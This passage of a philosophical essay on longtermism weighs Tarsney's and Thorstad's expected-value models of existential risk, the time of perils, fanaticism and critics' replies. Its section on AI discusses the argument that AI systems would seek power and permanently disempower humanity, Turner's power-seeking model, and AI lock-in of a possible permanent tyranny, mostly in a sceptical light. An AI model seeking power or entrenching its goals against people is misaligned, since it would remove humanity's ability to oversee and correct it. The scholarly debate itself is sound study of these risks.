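The results so far each use a single value of r, but nobody knows what r is. To account for this uncertainty, we have to calculate the grant's value at each candidate rate and average those values, rather than average the rates first. Suppose you think r is equally likely to be 10⁻³ or 10⁻⁵. If it is 10⁻⁵, the pandemic grant is worth 33,200 times the benchmark, and a 50% chance of that gives an expected value of about 16,600 times the benchmark. Putting the average rate of about 5 × 10⁻⁴ into the equation would instead give about 0.005 times the benchmark.

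The low rate dominates because it is the only one under which much value remains after a long time. With these two rates, the chance that no nullifying event has happened after 10,000 years is half of e^(−10) plus half of e^(−0.1), or 45%, and nearly all of that comes from the low rate. At the average rate, the chance would be 0.6%. Someone looking back after 10,000 years without a nullifying event would conclude that the rate had almost certainly been low. The same effect appears in economics. *Social Discounting and the Long Rate of Interest* (2013) recounts Weitzman's 1998 argument that when people disagree about the discount rate, we should discount the very distant future at the lowest rate possible.

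Tarsney does not specify a full probability distribution for r, because the answer would depend almost entirely on guesses about its tail. If you spread your credence evenly over rates close to zero, the average of 1/r⁴ is infinite, and the grant's expected value is finite only because the stars will burn out. Wilkinson, in *The unexpected value of the future*, argues that our evidence about the far future supports a distribution that ordinary expected value theory can't evaluate at all. He proposes an extension of the theory that he thinks rescues longtermism.

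Tarsney instead asks what the lowest reasonable credences would be. He thinks it would be overconfident to put the chance of space settlement below one in a thousand, or to put the chance that r is 10⁻⁶ or lower, if settlement happens, below one in a thousand. Together, these minimums give a one-in-a-million chance of a future in which the pandemic grant is worth at least 47.4 million times as much as the health grant. That chance alone makes the pandemic grant's expected value at least 47 times the health grant's, provided that the other cases aren't bad on balance.

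He then adds a 1% chance of settlement at 80% of the speed of light. He also adds a one-in-a-million chance of Dyson spheres, structures that capture a star's energy and could use it to run simulated minds, enough for 10²⁵ happy lives per star. These additions raise the multiple to 160 billion. An anonymous referee objected that the chances of Dyson spheres and of such fast travel might be as small as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Tarsney considers this overconfident but admits that he can't prove it. If the referee is right, the 160 billion no longer holds, but the 47 still does, because it assumes slow travel and ordinary people living on planets. The 47 would fall below 1 only if your credence in the combination of space settlement and a rate of 10⁻⁶ were less than about 1 in 47 million.

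### Tiny probabilities

In the calculation that gives 47, the chance that the grant both makes the difference and leads to a stable, spacefaring future is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 10⁻⁶, or 2 in 100 quintillion. Letting tiny probabilities of enormous benefits decide what to do is known as fanaticism, and many people think we shouldn't maximise expected value in such cases. Tarsney concludes that longtermism comfortably survives his challenge if we are willing to maximise expected value anyway, but that otherwise the case for it depends on how likely we think space settlement and low rates are. Someone who considers them more likely than not, and puts p at 10⁻⁷, relies on probabilities of around 10⁻⁸ rather than 10⁻²⁰.

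In a 2022 critique of an earlier draft of Tarsney's paper, Friedman, Woodworth and Lonsberry object that he accepts tiny probabilities only up to a point. Suppose a stranger promises to create a vast number of happy lives if you hand over your wallet. For any fixed chance that she is telling the truth, she can name a number large enough to give her offer more expected value than settling the galaxy. They think that anyone who consistently maximizes expected value should worry about such offers and about infinite rewards in heaven, and that the speed of spaceships would hardly matter.

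In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2018) tries to find a principled limit on when we must take long shots. He starts from a weaker rule than expected value, called stochastic dominance. One option dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching each level of value, and a better chance of reaching some level. A long shot can't dominate a sure gain when we consider the two alone, because the sure gain is certain to reach its own level. But if you care about the total value in the world, you must also account for your great uncertainty about everything your choice doesn't affect. Adding that uncertainty to both options can remove the sure gain's advantage, so that the long shot dominates and even a person who distrusts expected value must take it. The requirement lapses when the long shot's advantage depends on small enough probabilities. In the million-dollar example,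 Tarsney thinks the pandemic grant is probably still mandatory if it has the higher expected value, but he calls the case borderline.

Tarsney's *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, a 2023 working paper published in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research* in 2024, makes the opposing view harder to hold. It distinguishes small probabilities from small differences in probability. A voter's candidate usually has a reasonable chance of winning anyway, and one more vote raises that chance very slightly. Similarly, humanity may have a 60% chance of survival, which a grant may raise very slightly. A rule to ignore improbable outcomes doesn't apply here, because neither survival nor extinction is improbable. Tarsney shows that a general refusal to make sacrifices for such small shifts conflicts with three plausible principles: that preferences shouldn't run in a circle, that we should prefer what is better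 in a minimal and obvious sense, and that for any outcome, a better and a worse one are possible. He recommends a middle position on which rationality requires neither fanaticism nor its opposite.

This helps with only one of the small numbers in the case for the pandemic grant. The 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ is a difference between two ordinary probabilities, but the one-in-a-million chance of a stable interstellar civilisation is itself a small probability, so someone who ignores outcomes that unlikely will still ignore it.

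### The size and sign of the effect

Tarsney gives only a minimal argument for his value of p, and concedes that a critic could argue for a lower one, perhaps because the world is so chaotic that we can't foresee a grant's effects even a few decades ahead, or so set in its course that we can't change it. The cubic growth model is not very sensitive to p, because the threshold for r varies with the fourth root of p. A p 100 times smaller lowers the threshold only from 0.000135 to about 0.000043. On Earth, however, a p just six times smaller would make the pandemic grant lose at every value of r.

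With Todd's figure of 10⁻⁷, however, the pandemic grant wins on Earth even with a nullifying event every 17 years. Friedman and colleagues would object that starting Tarsney's clock after 1,000 years assumes the persistence that a sceptic doubts. Averting a catastrophe this century makes no difference to the year 3000 if another one follows next century. They are right that p has to include this risk, but we can estimate its effect. At Rees's even odds of surviving each century, humanity would have a 1 in 512 chance of getting through the nine centuries after this one. That would reduce Todd's p to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is still about 10,000 times Tarsney's figure.

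They also ask why we should look so far ahead. If extinction came soon, seven billion people might each lose about 40 years of life, or 280 billion QALYs in total. (They mistakenly give 28 billion.) Research that lowered the risk by more than 1 in 28 million would then do more good than the health grant, even counting only people already alive. Todd's estimate is above that threshold, so anyone who relies on it can defend the pandemic grant without appealing to the far future.

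The sign of p worries me more than its size would if the sign were settled.

Because p is the difference between two probabilities, it can be negative. If a grant for pandemic research has a 3 in 10¹⁴ chance of saving civilisation and a 1 in 10¹⁴ chance of destroying it, p is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, the value Tarsney uses. If the two chances are swapped, p is −2 × 10⁻¹⁴, and at r = 10⁻⁵ the grant's expected harm is 33,200 times the health grant's expected good. Tarsney sets harmful side effects aside because, he argues, most real disagreements are about something else.

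Forecasters disagree about the yearly risk of extinction, and whether a policy looks good or bad can depend on whose forecasts we trust. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2024) weighs the benefits of faster science against the danger that it helps someone engineer a deadly virus. He estimates that specialists' forecasts of the yearly extinction risk are 140 times those of superforecasters, people with a strong record on short-range questions. With the specialists' forecasts, one version of his model implies that we shouldn't speed up science if the future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare. With the superforecasters' forecasts, the future would have to be worth vastly more for the model to imply this.

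The value of survival could also be negative. Friedman and colleagues point out that Tarsney's minimum credences include a small chance of a wonderful future among the stars but no matching chance of a terrible one. He assumes in a footnote that, leaving aside the Dyson sphere futures, the expected value of a settled star is at least zero. But settlers might take factory farming with them, or run simulated minds that suffer. On Tarsney's figures, a star full of suffering minds would be bad enough to cancel out the expected value of an ordinary settled star even if it were only about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ times as probable. The critics doubt that this overturns his conclusion, since the good extreme may still outweigh the bad one. Tarsney does consider that civilisations might drift between good and bad states, so that survival is worth almost nothing on average. He replies that such an exact balance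 would be an improbable coincidence, but the average could still be negative.

### If the rate changes over time

Tarsney keeps r constant throughout the far future. As Thornley notes, this is compatible with a risk that is high today and falls over the next 1,000 years, because the period Tarsney models starts after that. Tarsney doesn't assume that the risk keeps falling. Settling other planets would protect us from asteroids but would offer little defence against engineered pathogens or a hostile superintelligence, and a century ago hardly anyone could have imagined the risks that worry us most now. In a talk on the same subject, *Can we predictably improve the far future?*, Tarsney compares our position to that of someone in 1800 trying to shape the long-run future without the ideas of evolution or computing.

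Whether r rises or falls over time greatly affects the value of the pandemic grant. Suppose r is 10⁻³ for the first 5,000 years of the far future and 10⁻⁵ from then on. The chance of reaching the safer period without a nullifying event is only 0.7%, but in the cubic growth model the grant is still worth about 235 times the benchmark. If the safer period comes first, the grant is worth about a fiftieth of the benchmark.

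## Thorstad on high risk and the time of perils

Tarsney models the period starting a thousand years from now, so most of his argument leaves open how dangerous the centuries before that will be. Many longtermists expect the next century to be very dangerous. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in that time at one in six, and participants at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risk gave a median estimate of 19% for human extinction by 2100. Thorstad calls the view that existential risk this century is very high "existential risk pessimism", and uses 20% as a concrete figure.

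Many pessimists also accept what Thorstad calls the astronomical value thesis, the claim that the best available ways to reduce existential risk today have astronomical value. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) argues that pessimism undermines this thesis unless the danger will soon pass. This may seem surprising, since we usually do more about likely threats than about unlikely ones. He grants pessimists their usual assumptions about value and expected value so that they could accept his argument.

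In the 2022 working paper, Thorstad called it "probably false" that the danger will soon pass. *High risk, low reward*, the version he later published in *Philosophy and Public Affairs*, makes the weaker claim that the arguments for this view are inconclusive. Critics have since asked whether either claim is enough for his argument.

### The Simple Model

The argument begins with a model that Thorstad took from Ord, who is a pessimist himself. The model assumes that every century of human existence has the same value v and the same risk r of existential catastrophe, and that every such catastrophe causes human extinction. The future is then worth v(1 − r)/r, by the sum in the first section.

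Suppose we cut this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leave later risks as they are. The chance of getting through the century goes up by f × r. Getting through it is worth v for the century itself plus v(1 − r)/r for the centuries after it, which comes to v/r. The value of the cut is therefore

f × r × v/r = f × v

and the level of risk has dropped out. A 10% cut is worth a tenth of a century whether it takes the risk from 20% to 18% or from 2% to 1.8%. When the risk is ten times higher, the same proportional cut saves humanity ten times as often, but the future it saves is only a tenth as long. Even removing this century's risk altogether is worth just one century.

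The pessimist's case gets worse if we compare cuts of the same absolute size, which she might prefer because a 10% cut is harder to achieve when the risk is high. Cutting the risk by a fixed amount f is worth f × v/r, so a cut of one percentage point is worth half a century's value if the risk is 2%, but a twentieth of a century's value if it is 20%.

The model's assumption of constant value is unrealistic because later centuries may contain more people with better lives. Thorstad therefore lets the value of a century grow with time. Under quadratic growth, the tenth century from now is worth 100 times as much as the present one, and under cubic growth, 1,000 times as much. The table gives the value of a 10% cut in this century's risk.

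| Growth in the value of a century | Risk of 20% a century | Risk of 0.2% a century |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| Linear | 0.5v | 50v |
| Quadratic | 4.5v | 49,950v |
| Cubic | 60.5v | about 75 million v |

The quadratic row comes from f × v × (2 − r)/r², and the cubic row from f × v × (r² − 6r + 6)/r³. Growth raises the value of reducing risk for both optimists and pessimists, but far more for optimists, because they expect humanity to survive until the valuable centuries arrive. Thorstad doubts that cubic growth will last, or start soon enough to matter. Demographers expect the world's population to shrink eventually, and cubic growth would require people to keep settling space in every direction for many centuries.

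Still, 60.5 centuries is a lot of value. Whether it counts as astronomical depends on the cost of reducing the risk from 20% to 18%, which the model doesn't include.

Assuming that our efforts will keep working doesn't help much either. If we could cut the risk by a fraction f in every future century, the benefit would be v/r × f/(1 − f), where v is the value of a century and r is the risk per century. At 20% risk, a permanent 10% cut is worth five-ninths of a century, and a permanent 90% cut is worth 45 centuries. The pessimist needs the risk to become very low before an existential catastrophe occurs.

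### The time of perils

Carl Sagan suggested that a civilisation becomes able to destroy itself soon after it discovers science, and that some civilisations learn to limit the danger and survive. The time of perils hypothesis applies this idea to humanity, holding that existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if we survive the next few centuries.

Let the perilous period last N centuries with risk r in each, and let the risk afterwards be s. A cut of f in this century's risk is then worth

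f × v × [1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + f × r × (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × v(1 − s)/s

The first term is the benefit during the perilous period, which cannot exceed one century's value. The second is the benefit afterwards, which can be very large. With two perilous centuries at 20% risk each, a 10% cut in one century's risk raises humanity's chance of reaching safety by 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 1.6 percentage points. If the later risk is 0.01% a century, reaching safety is worth 9,999 centuries, and 1.6% of that is about 160 centuries.

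| Later risk per century | 2 perilous centuries | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 3.0v | 0.1v |

(In the running text of his penultimate draft, Thorstad gives 160v for a later risk of 0.1%. His own table and formula give 16v.)

If the time of perils lasts fifty centuries, the safety that follows hardly matters, because humanity has only about a 1 in 70,000 chance of reaching it. Thorstad compares this to risks in your own life. If you had a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend and could expect a long life afterwards, you should try hard to survive the weekend. If the danger lasted all year, you would do better to enjoy the time you had.

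A short time of perils also reverses the effect of pessimism on proportional cuts. In the 160v case, lowering the perilous risk from 20% to 2% reduces the value of a 10% cut to about 20v. So a pessimist who expects two dangerous centuries followed by safety is right that her pessimism makes a proportional cut more valuable, provided she has good reason to expect the safety.

She has some reason to doubt that the risk is constant. Our species has existed for about 3,000 centuries, which would have been practically impossible at a risk of 20% a century, so she must already believe that the risk has risen sharply. Ord puts the risk from natural causes at 1 in 10,000 a century, the same as the 0.01% in the bottom row of the table. To reach the 160v case, we would therefore have to remove nearly all the risk that humans have added, but we wouldn't have to become any safer from asteroids and volcanoes.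 However, pessimists blame technology for the rise, and technology will probably keep becoming more powerful.

### Wisdom, wealth and space

Sagan thought that our power had outrun our wisdom, and Ord hopes that humanity will mature by acquiring virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad finds too little detail here to support a large fall in risk. For example, a country with 5% of the world's population that cares only about its own citizens ignores 95% of the people a catastrophe would kill. If unity led all countries to act as one, they would attach at most twenty times as much importance to preventing the catastrophe, and pessimists need the risk to fall by much more than that.

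But this compares a change in how much governments care with a change in risk, which are different things. If governments cared twenty times as much, the risk might fall by a factor of two or of a thousand, depending on what their extra effort could achieve. Thorstad has a stronger point when he asks why we should expect such a change, and neither Sagan nor Ord gives much of an answer.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2020 growth model does describe a mechanism by which risk could fall. An economy produces consumption C and safety H, and the risk at any time is proportional to C^ε/H^β, where ε and β measure how strongly consumption and safety affect the risk. If both outputs double, the risk is multiplied by 2^(ε−β). When β is larger than ε, growth therefore lowers the risk even if society keeps dividing its resources in the same way. When ε is somewhat larger, society has to shift resources into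 safety. Aschenbrenner shows that this would be optimal under certain conditions, because as people get richer, extra consumption means less to them and their lives become more valuable to protect. Risk may then rise for a while before falling towards zero.

Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the time of perils hypothesis, but he has two main doubts. The model makes consumption the source of danger, which suits climate change better than engineered pandemics or AI, where the danger comes from technology itself. The model also assumes that society allocates resources optimally, but safety benefits the whole world, so each country has a reason to let others pay for it. Pessimists themselves complain that governments spend far too little on safety.

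A defender can reply that richer people will want to spend more on safety whatever the source of the danger. That is plausible, but the spending reduces risk only if it can buy effective protection. Thorstad gives the example of asteroid deflection, which Ord thinks we shouldn't develop yet because someone could use the same technology to steer an asteroid towards Earth.

Like Tarsney, Thorstad doubts that settling nearby planets would do much against engineered pathogens or a hostile superintelligence. It would mainly reduce natural risks, which make up a tiny part of Ord's one-in-six estimate. He accepts that a civilisation spread across many star systems might be much safer, but expects spreading that far to take many millennia.

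Rendall (2024), in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, replies that our species, like others, is more likely to survive if it is widely distributed. Even if most settlements died out, a few isolated ones could still have a long future, although he concedes that expansion might create new dangers. The strength of his reply depends largely on whether anyone could build a weapon that destroys settlements across interstellar distances, and on how soon wide settlement would lower the risk. In the table, a 10% cut is worth 26.9v if wide settlement brings the risk down to 0.01% after ten centuries, but 0.1v if it takes fifty.

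### Could AI end the danger?

Thorstad sets aside the argument that advanced AI might end the time of perils, for instance by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage every other risk. He thinks this argument raises too many questions for a single paper.

The researcher Carl Shulman argues more broadly, in a comment on a forum post about discounting, that existential risk will quite likely approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives. Cheap detection and sterilisation could protect us against biological attacks, and AI systems that share our goals could block those that don't. AI police could also enforce treaties against weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. He gives humanity a better than even chance of reaching a stable state of this kind.

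*AGI and Lock-In*, a 2022 report by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Shulman, explains how an institution might last that long. Human institutions change partly because their members die and their successors want different things. An AI system could keep exact copies of its goals and use backups to correct errors, so an institution run by such systems might pursue the same goals for millions of years. But this would work just as well for a tyranny, and a permanent tyranny would itself be an existential catastrophe, so stability alone is not enough for the pessimist.

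In *Extinction risk and longtermism*, also from 2024, Rendall adds that AI may be a danger we face only once. We run the risk of nuclear war every year, but if we survive the arrival of superintelligent AI, much of the danger from it may be over. To secure our long-term survival, the AI would also have to protect us from other risks. If AI accounted for half of a 20% risk and its share disappeared after this century, the remaining 10% would still leave an average of only nine further centuries. Rendall thinks we could reasonably assign a 5 or 10% probability to something securing our long-term survival, whether AI, space settlement or an unforeseen development.

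In later work on AI, Thorstad questions the pessimism instead. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) examines the argument that AI systems with many different goals would all seek power, because power helps with almost any goal, and would end up permanently disempowering humanity. Thorstad replies that the usefulness of power isn't enough to establish this. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument works only if AI systems would want power so much, and care so little about the consequences, that they would accept a catastrophe to get it.

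Some researchers have tried to prove that AI systems would tend to seek power. In a model by Alexander Turner and colleagues, if you shuffle an agent's rewards among the possible states of the world, at least as many arrangements favour keeping its options open as favour shutting down. Thorstad objects that an agent acts on the rewards it has, and that we learn little about what it will do by counting rearrangements of them.

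If he is right, one of the main reasons for putting existential risk at 20% is weaker. On his Simple Model, a lower risk would make each percentage point we remove more valuable, though there would be fewer to remove. Even then, we wouldn't know whether AI could protect us from other dangers, so Shulman's argument would still need an answer.

### A one per cent chance of safety

In *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, Richard Yetter Chappell (2025) argues that the pessimist doesn't need the time of perils hypothesis to be likely, because we should average over the possibilities, and even a 1% chance of enormous stakes can dominate the average.

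Suppose you are 99% confident that the perilous period will last fifty centuries, so that a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 0.1v. You give the remaining 1% to the case with two perilous centuries and a later risk of 0.01%. The cut is then worth

0.99 × 0.1v + 0.01 × 160v ≈ 1.7v

which is 17 times the figure you would get by relying on the likelier case alone. A credence of 1 in 1,600 in the safe future would be enough to double the original value. The effect is stronger still if the later risk might be one in a million, because the 160v becomes 16,000v and a 1% chance of it is worth 160v. This is the same effect that uncertainty about the rate had in Tarsney's model.

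Thorstad answered in December 2025 on *Reflective Altruism*, the blog where he criticises effective altruism. In *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, he objects to giving a substantial probability to a strong claim about the future without first arguing for it. Anyone can invent a scenario with high stakes. His example is the "time of carols", in which everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever, and he says he would happily give it a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The probabilities of incompatible scenarios can't add up to more than one, so most of them must be very low.

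Thorstad then lists what the strongest versions of the time of perils hypothesis require. Existential risk must be 10 or 20% this century, start falling within a few centuries, fall by perhaps four or five orders of magnitude, and stay low for something like a million or a billion years. He doesn't think it obvious that this combination deserves a probability near 1%, or even near 10⁻¹⁵.

In the comments, Chappell replies that his post was about how expected value works and wasn't meant to establish any particular probability. He finds Shulman's case for lasting safety reasonably plausible, and sees no reason why the burden of proof should fall on his own starting assumptions rather than Thorstad's. Another commenter, David Mathers, points out that people generally want humanity to survive and will probably go on wanting it, whereas hardly anyone wants an eternity of carols. That gives us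 some reason to expect people to work towards a safe future.

Chappell is right that "inconclusive" isn't enough. To keep the value of the cut near 0.1v, Thorstad would have to show that even the 160v case deserves a credence well below 1 in 1,600, and his objections to wisdom, wealth and space settlement don't show that. His point about specific claims is stronger against the very large numbers. Halving the later risk roughly doubles the value of reaching safety, so a future that is ten times safer adds as much to the expected value only if it is at least a tenth as probable. Someone who gives 1% credence to a later risk of 0.01% needs a separate argument for giving 1% to a risk of one in a billion.

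### Removing zeroes

In his book manuscript *Beyond longtermism*, Thorstad uses a strategy he calls "shedding zeroes", in which each objection takes some orders of magnitude off the value of longtermist projects. He doesn't expect any single objection to defeat longtermism. Someone might think, for example, that the best longtermist project is 10¹⁵ times as good as the best alternative. If she gives a one-in-100,000 chance to the kind of safe future her estimate assumes, that factor falls to 10¹⁰. Doubts about population growth, about whether the future will be good and about fanaticism might each reduce it further. Thorstad accepts that the case for longtermism may withstand one such concession, but he doesn't think it can withstand a dozen.

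*Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*, which Thorstad published in *Ethics* in 2024, argues that three mistakes inflate longtermists' estimates of the value of reducing existential risk, potentially by orders of magnitude. The first is to treat a cut in the total risk over all future time as if it were a cut in this century's risk. Bostrom's estimate that reducing risk by a millionth of a percentage point would save 100 million lives assumes that humanity could last a billion years. But to have even a millionth of a percent chance of lasting that long, we would need an average risk below about two in a million per century. The second mistake is to ignore background risk, since people we save from a pandemic may die out in a nuclear war soon afterwards. The third is to assume, as longtermists often do, that future people will fill whatever space and resources they have, while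 demographers expect numbers to fall as people choose smaller families.

The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) replies in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* that these corrections are far too small to matter. The argument starts from an estimate that the future could contain 10⁵² happy people. If that estimate has a 0.01% chance of being right, the expected number is 10⁴⁸, and reducing the chance of extinction by 10⁻²⁰ saves 10²⁸ of them in expectation. Dividing by another hundred makes no practical difference. The argument works if we accept both the 0.01% and the rule of maximising expected value however small the probabilities, which are two of the things in dispute.

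The combined effect of these objections also depends on whether they are independent. A civilisation that has settled thousands of stars is probably both larger and harder to destroy, so someone who doubts space settlement shouldn't apply the full discount for both population and safety. But some longtermist estimates leave little room for further discounts. Under Tarsney's most cautious assumptions, the pandemic grant was only 47 times as good as the health grant, so two more objections that each cut the pandemic grant's value tenfold would reverse the result.

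### What a short future is still worth

Thorstad allows that reducing existential risk may be very valuable even if its value isn't astronomical, and that the benefits to people alive today might justify some of the work by themselves. A rough calculation, which is not his, shows how much his model leaves. Six billion QALYs a year, the figure Tarsney uses for civilisation on Earth, comes to 6 × 10¹¹ a century. Suppose the risk is 20% in every century and never falls, and that $1 million lowers this century's risk by one in ten million. An absolute cut of f is worth f × v/r, so the value is

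10⁻⁷ × 6 × 10¹¹/0.2 = 300,000 QALYs

or thirty times what Tarsney's philanthropists would get by spending the money on public health.

The size of the cut is speculative, because nobody has measured the effect of such spending. It matches the figure Tarsney derived from Todd's estimate. The grant would do as much good as public health spending at a cut of about one in 300 million. If we used Tarsney's own deliberately low figure of 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, the grant would be worth 0.06 QALYs, or about three weeks of healthy life.

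Most of the 300,000 QALYs would also come fairly soon. A fifth of them, 60,000, would come this century, and those alone are six times the public health benchmark. Only about 11% would come more than 1,000 years from now, when Tarsney's far future begins. A pessimist who rejects the time of perils hypothesis could therefore still have a strong reason to spend money on preventing extinction, but the far future would be only a small part of that reason.
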